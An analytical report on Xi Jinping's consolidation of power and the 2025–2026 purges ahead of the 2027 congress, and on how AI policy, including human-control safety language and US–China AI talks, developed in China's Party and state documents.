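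The 1982 constitution limited the presidency to two terms, as part of an effort under Deng to prevent another Mao. On 11 March 2018 the legislature deleted the limit by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions and one invalid ballot. Official commentators argued that the change merely brought the presidency into line with the Party and military posts, which had no written limit. That was legally correct, but under Jiang and Hu the three offices had in practice gone together, so the limit on the presidency, the weakest of them, had made it roughly clear when the leader would leave.

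After that, only custom limited him to two terms. In 2021 the Central Committee passed a resolution on Party history that, in Carnegie's reading, placed Xi beside Mao and Deng. In October 2022 he became General Secretary for a third time at 69, past the old retirement age. Li Keqiang, though only 67, left the Central Committee, and Xi filled the Standing Committee with his own supporters. In March 2023 the legislature gave him a third term as President by 2,952 votes to none.

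### The purges of 2025 and 2026

The military commission that Xi formed in 2022 had seven members. By October 2026 it had two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). The defence minister, Li Shangfu, was removed first, in 2023, followed by the head of the army's political department, Miao Hua. In October 2025 a plenum ratified the expulsion of nine senior officials, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen.

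In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. Zhang's case was more surprising because his father had fought alongside Xi's father in the north-west, and Xi had kept him on in 2022 at the age of 72. The army's newspaper accused the two generals of disobedience as well as theft, saying they had undermined the chairman's authority over the commission. The evidence against them is not public.

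The Central Committee also expelled civilian leaders. Its plenum of 26 to 29 October 2026 confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of the Politburo member Ma Xingrui and the diplomat Liu Jianchao, according to Loo's *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026). The 2022 congress had elected 205 full members, and 162 attended the plenum, according to the CPC Central Committee's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The plenum also promoted Zhang Shengmin, who had led the army's anti-corruption work, to the Politburo. He was the first person to join that body between congresses in more than thirty years, according to La República's *China eleva a un actor clave en las purgas de Xi* (2026).

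On 24 November Chen Jining, Party secretary of Shanghai, a post Xi once held, became the fourth member of the present Politburo to fall, after He Weidong, Ma and Zhang Youxia. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) mentions only suspected severe violations of discipline and laws, and Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, says he has no idea what got Chen into trouble. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, suggest that Chen Jining lost his protection when Chen Xi, the former personnel chief who led a network of officials from Tsinghua University, retired in the summer. They also think Xi may be clearing away possible challengers before the next congress. They acknowledge that both ideas are guesses.

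The scale of the purges has no precedent since Mao's time, according to Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026), a discussion with Torigian. Analysts disagree about what it means. One view is that only a very strong leader could remove both of his top generals and four Politburo members without visible resistance. Yang argues instead that Xi is insecure and brings down anyone who looks like a successor. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of Brookings, quoted by Infobae, stress that Xi has turned on his own allies. They expect him to have less trouble finding replacements than finding people he trusts, and to become more isolated.

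Xulio Ríos, a Spanish China specialist interviewed for the same article, thinks that removing rivals explains only part of the campaign. He also sees it as an attempt to make a party of about 100 million members carry out orders. Discipline bodies punished 680,000 people between January and September 2026, but only 105 held provincial or ministerial rank or above, and most of the rest were too junior to threaten anyone in Beijing. In a speech published in October, Xi complained that officials profess loyalty while ignoring or misapplying instructions.

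The evidence for Xi's strength is better than the evidence about his state of mind. No institution has blocked a removal, and no colleague has publicly defended anyone he purged. But Xi chose or promoted most of the people he has purged since 2023, so unlike Zhou Yongkang, they can't be the remains of a rival faction. Either he misjudged them or he no longer trusts people he once judged correctly. In both cases, he can dismiss his subordinates but has trouble finding reliable ones.

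### The 2027 congress and the succession

The next Party congress will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027, according to People's Daily's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Xi has not announced that he will stay on, but almost all analysts expect him to. Damien Ma, writing for Carnegie, considers it clear that Xi intends to serve a fourth term as General Secretary, until 2032, when he would be 79. Ríos also expects a fourth term but warns that the lack of an heir does not make it certain.

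Open opposition has come from outside China. On 26 November Xue Jian, a Chinese entrepreneur in Tokyo, published a letter asking Xi to decline a fourth term and let a committee take over. The letter is not evidence of dissent inside the leadership.

Xi has no visible successor. Chen Jining had been the most plausible candidate of the next generation. Political watchers had expected him to join the Standing Committee in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026), and the Yale political scientist Daniel Mattingly had called him a potential successor for 2032. Ríos mentions Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who already sits on the Standing Committee, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi is preparing him. Ding is 64 and would be 70 in 2032, so he looks more like an emergency replacement than the next long-serving leader.

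Neil Thomas and two colleagues at the Asia Society Policy Institute, also quoted by Infobae, say Xi has delayed naming an heir because both naming one and waiting carry risks. An heir needs time and authority to prepare, but officials would start to court him, and Xi could not fully control what he did. Without an heir, Xi's death or illness would leave the choice to the Central Committee, which for decades has not decided a succession without a dominant leader or powerful elders. Hu and Xi each spent at least five years on the Standing Committee before taking over. If Xi means to leave in 2032 and follow that pattern, his successor should join the Standing Committee in 2027.

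## How technology and AI entered the agenda of Party and state

As governor of Fujian, Xi could start a digital programme by writing a page of instructions on a professor's proposal. A General Secretary goes through more steps, most of which produce a public document. The documents on AI show fairly precisely when it became a priority, but less clearly why.

### From subject to policy

Party bodies called leading groups and central commissions coordinate work that involves several ministries. A ministry can ignore another ministry's request, but it would find it hard to ignore one from a body that Xi chairs. In February 2014 he became head of a new leading group for network security and informatization, which became a commission in 2018. Its office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that later led the drafting of the country's rules on generative AI.

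Study sessions teach the Politburo about a subject and show lower-ranking officials what Xi thinks of it. They take place about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting, according to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Party staff choose the expert and fit the lecture to the leader's priorities, according to an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk. This took more than three months in one case in 2013, and there can be three rehearsals. Xi is therefore unlikely to hear anything unexpected. The sessions mostly broadcast views he already holds, but ministries take note of them. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidelines on blockchain.

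The Politburo holds a limited number of study sessions. According to the list in People's Daily, the present Politburo studied energy technology, employment, border defence and culture in its first two years. It did not study AI until later, although ChatGPT came out five weeks after its first session.

Congress reports and plenum decisions give a subject more weight, because the whole Party must carry out these documents. Five-year plans add targets and money. The Central Committee adopts recommendations for the plan, the State Council (the cabinet) drafts the full plan from them, and the legislature approves it the following March. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans.

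Only part of this material is in Xi's own words. His major speeches appear in full, but the readout of a study session is Xinhua's summary of what he said. The government under the premier writes State Council documents, even when they closely follow Xi's instructions.

### The 2017 plan and the first AI session

Xi took up technology early, moving a study session out of the leadership compound to Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, in September 2013. In 2016 the Party and the government issued a joint strategy for growth through innovation. AI was one subject among many until July 2017, when the State Council published its three-stage New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

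| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's most advanced | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies leading the world | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan | First body of AI law, and the capacity to assess and control safety |
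| 2030 | Leading the world overall, with China a major centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan | A more complete body of law and ethics |

The goal for 2030 drew most of the attention abroad. The last column matters as much for what followed, because it shows that the government planned from the start to regulate AI. But the safety targets have no measure, unlike the industry targets, which are sums of money.

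Xi's own statements came a little later. In his report to the Party congress in October 2017, he called for integrating the internet, big data and AI with the real economy. On 31 October 2018, the Politburo held its first study session on AI, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi called AI a strategic technology, asked for more basic research and told officials to study and prevent its potential risks. He wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". ChinaTalk presumes that the session was meant to clarify how officials should carry out the 2017 plan, which fits the session's timing and content.

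### Risk beside growth, 2023–2024

The Politburo reacted to ChatGPT within five months of its release. It gave the subject one sentence in the readout of its economic meeting on 28 April 2023, telling officials to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The Chinese term for "general AI" is also the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most mental work. One sentence is too little to show which meaning the Politburo intended.

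Regulators moved faster than the Party did in developing its doctrine. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI. The rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and require companies to complete a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion.

On 18 October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. He mentioned it briefly in his speech, and the government published the text. The initiative asks developers to keep AI under human control and make it possible to review and trace, and it proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. It also supports an international AI body within the United Nations and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive blocs. The passages on monopolies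 and blocs were plainly about the United States. Washington had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China the day before, though Chinese officials must have written most of the text earlier.

In July 2024 a Party plenum adopted a long decision on reform that called on officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", as translated by two contributors to Webster and Loke's specialist forum, *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. The line appears in the section on public safety, near biosecurity and cybersecurity. That placed AI among the hazards the state must manage as well as the industries it promotes.

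### The session of 25 April 2025

By the second AI session, American controls had restricted China's access to advanced chips for more than two years, and in January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones. ChinaTalk points out that if preparation took the usual three months, planning for the session began at about the time of that release.

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture, and Xi then spoke. In the readout that CSET translated, Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", an admission that China was behind in some areas. He asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and a concentrated effort on high-end chips and foundational software, so that China would have a complete system under its own control. He thought China had an advantage in applications because of its plentiful data, broad industrial base and huge market.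 He wanted companies to lead innovation and the state to help through computing infrastructure, shared data, procurement, tax policy and AI education at every level of schooling.

Near the end, Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity. He wanted faster work on laws and ethical standards, and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. In the last paragraph, he called AI a potential "international public good" and promised help to poorer countries.

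Specialists disagreed about how much of this was new. In the forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a consultancy that works on AI safety in China, noted that the leadership had never called AI risks "unprecedented" before, and that such documents usually give safety a sentence or two, not a paragraph. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought this was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI risks so far. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018. She found no mention of large language models, AI agents or AGI, and pointed out that Zheng's field was computer vision and pattern recognition rather than the areas then advancing fastest.

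They also differed on Xi's aim. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China expected to compete by spreading AI across the economy and was not racing to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the passage on chips as a response to American policy and to falling behind on AI, which he thought China's leaders probably saw as an "existential threat". He summed up the message as "game on for AI supremacy". These views can be reconciled, because spreading AI across the economy also requires chips. But nothing in the readout indicates that Xi had chosen AGI as a national goal.

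Wagner and Zhou caution that Xi named no specific danger, so his "risks" could include AI systems escaping human control, unemployment, leaked data or forbidden political content.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The State Council turned the emphasis on applications into targets in August 2025, when it issued guidelines for the "AI Plus" initiative. They cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target is for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China is to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. The guidelines do not specify how officials should measure adoption, so the percentages will be hard to check.

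In October 2025 the plenum that confirmed General He Weidong's expulsion also adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Xi had led the drafting. The recommendations call for carrying out AI Plus in full, using AI to change how scientists do research, and improving AI laws, policies, application standards and ethical rules. The points about research and rules repeat the April readout of Xi's study session remarks almost word for word, so within six months his remarks had become a Party instruction. The legislature approved the full plan in March 2026.

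Legislation has been slower. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, provides for research support and stronger risk monitoring.

On 30 July 2026 the Politburo discussed the economy for the rest of the year and again called for AI Plus, a "smart economy" and a better system of AI governance, People's Daily reported. The Politburo's study session that afternoon was on modernising the armed forces, according to Xinhua. The plenum of October 2026 adopted a resolution on Party discipline, so it did not produce a major decision specifically on AI either.

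### Shanghai, July 2026

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025. Xi opened it himself on 17 July 2026, and his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is his fullest statement on AI. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. On safety, he said AI should be a trusted tool and "always under human control". He repeated the three measures of April 2025: monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

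The same paragraph ends with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, China's usual complaint about American chip controls. Elsewhere Xi valued China's "core smart economy industries" at at least 1 trillion yuan. If these are the same as the "core AI industry" in the 2017 plan, China has met its 2030 target four years early, but the different name makes this hard to confirm.

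Xi also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been set up in Shanghai. Li had proposed it at the conference a year before. Xi presented it as a response to the Global South, the poorer countries that have little say in how American and Chinese firms build AI. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Spread over more than 100 developing countries, the training places come to fewer than ten per country a year, which is enough to build contacts with officials and engineers but won't do much to close the skills gap.

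### The talks with Trump

China and the United States had discussed AI before 2026. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The new round began on 20 September 2026 in New York, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence about AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

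Xi was then in Washington for a state visit. According to the Chinese readout quoted in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, he told Trump on 24 September that both countries had strong AI capabilities and could jointly prevent misuse. In the same readout, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more. But a few hours earlier, Trump had written in a post, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was China's position too.

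The two governments agree on the main results. China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

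Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover methods of testing models and a direct way to send alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

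Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific group APEC. Afterwards Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without one, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only Xi's general statement that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to the principle, which extends what he accepted with Biden on nuclear weapons, but so far only the American side has announced it.

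By China's account, the dialogue began in New York in September. It is less clear whether the session due in November took place, because neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention it. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Chips and export controls were still in dispute when the leaders parted (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes "aggressive action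 together" very difficult.

### How seriously to take the safety language

Several facts suggest that Xi's concern about AI is real. He asked for controllable AI in 2018, before ChatGPT and before there were any AI talks with Washington to prepare for. His wording has since become more specific, and now covers monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which a government can build. The choice of lecturers also suggests concern. Gao Wen co-wrote a 2021 paper on security risks from AGI, and Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword. Party staff select these lecturers to suit Xi, and could easily have found people who dismissed the risks. According to ChinaTalk, Xi also sent a letter of high praise to Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who takes part in international meetings on AI safety.

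The other reading is that the language serves growth, Party control and diplomacy. The Chinese terms support this reading. The word for "safe" also means "secure", and by "controllable" chips and software Xi means ones that don't depend on foreigners, as the editor's notes in Webster and Loke explain. Wagner and Zhou describe the existing regulations as mainly about political content, privacy and bias. Abroad, the promise of a public good helps China win over countries that might adopt its models. ChinaTalk's deliberately cynical paraphrase is "work with China on AI, you'll get a good deal". Xi's emphasis also changes with his audience. On the day he spoke to Trump about safety risks, the AI passage in his *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026) to the APEC leaders was entirely about growth and wider use.

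The language appeared at home too early for diplomacy to be the whole explanation. But growth and control explain more of what the state has done. Its numerical targets are for output and adoption, and its strictest requirements concern what chatbots tell the public. The 2023 rules show that the Party will slow companies down when it fears losing control of information. Neither those rules nor the AI Plus guidelines put a comparable barrier in front of a model that could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operators. Xi's statements are therefore good evidence that he sees a danger, but they give little reason to think he would give up growth to avoid it.
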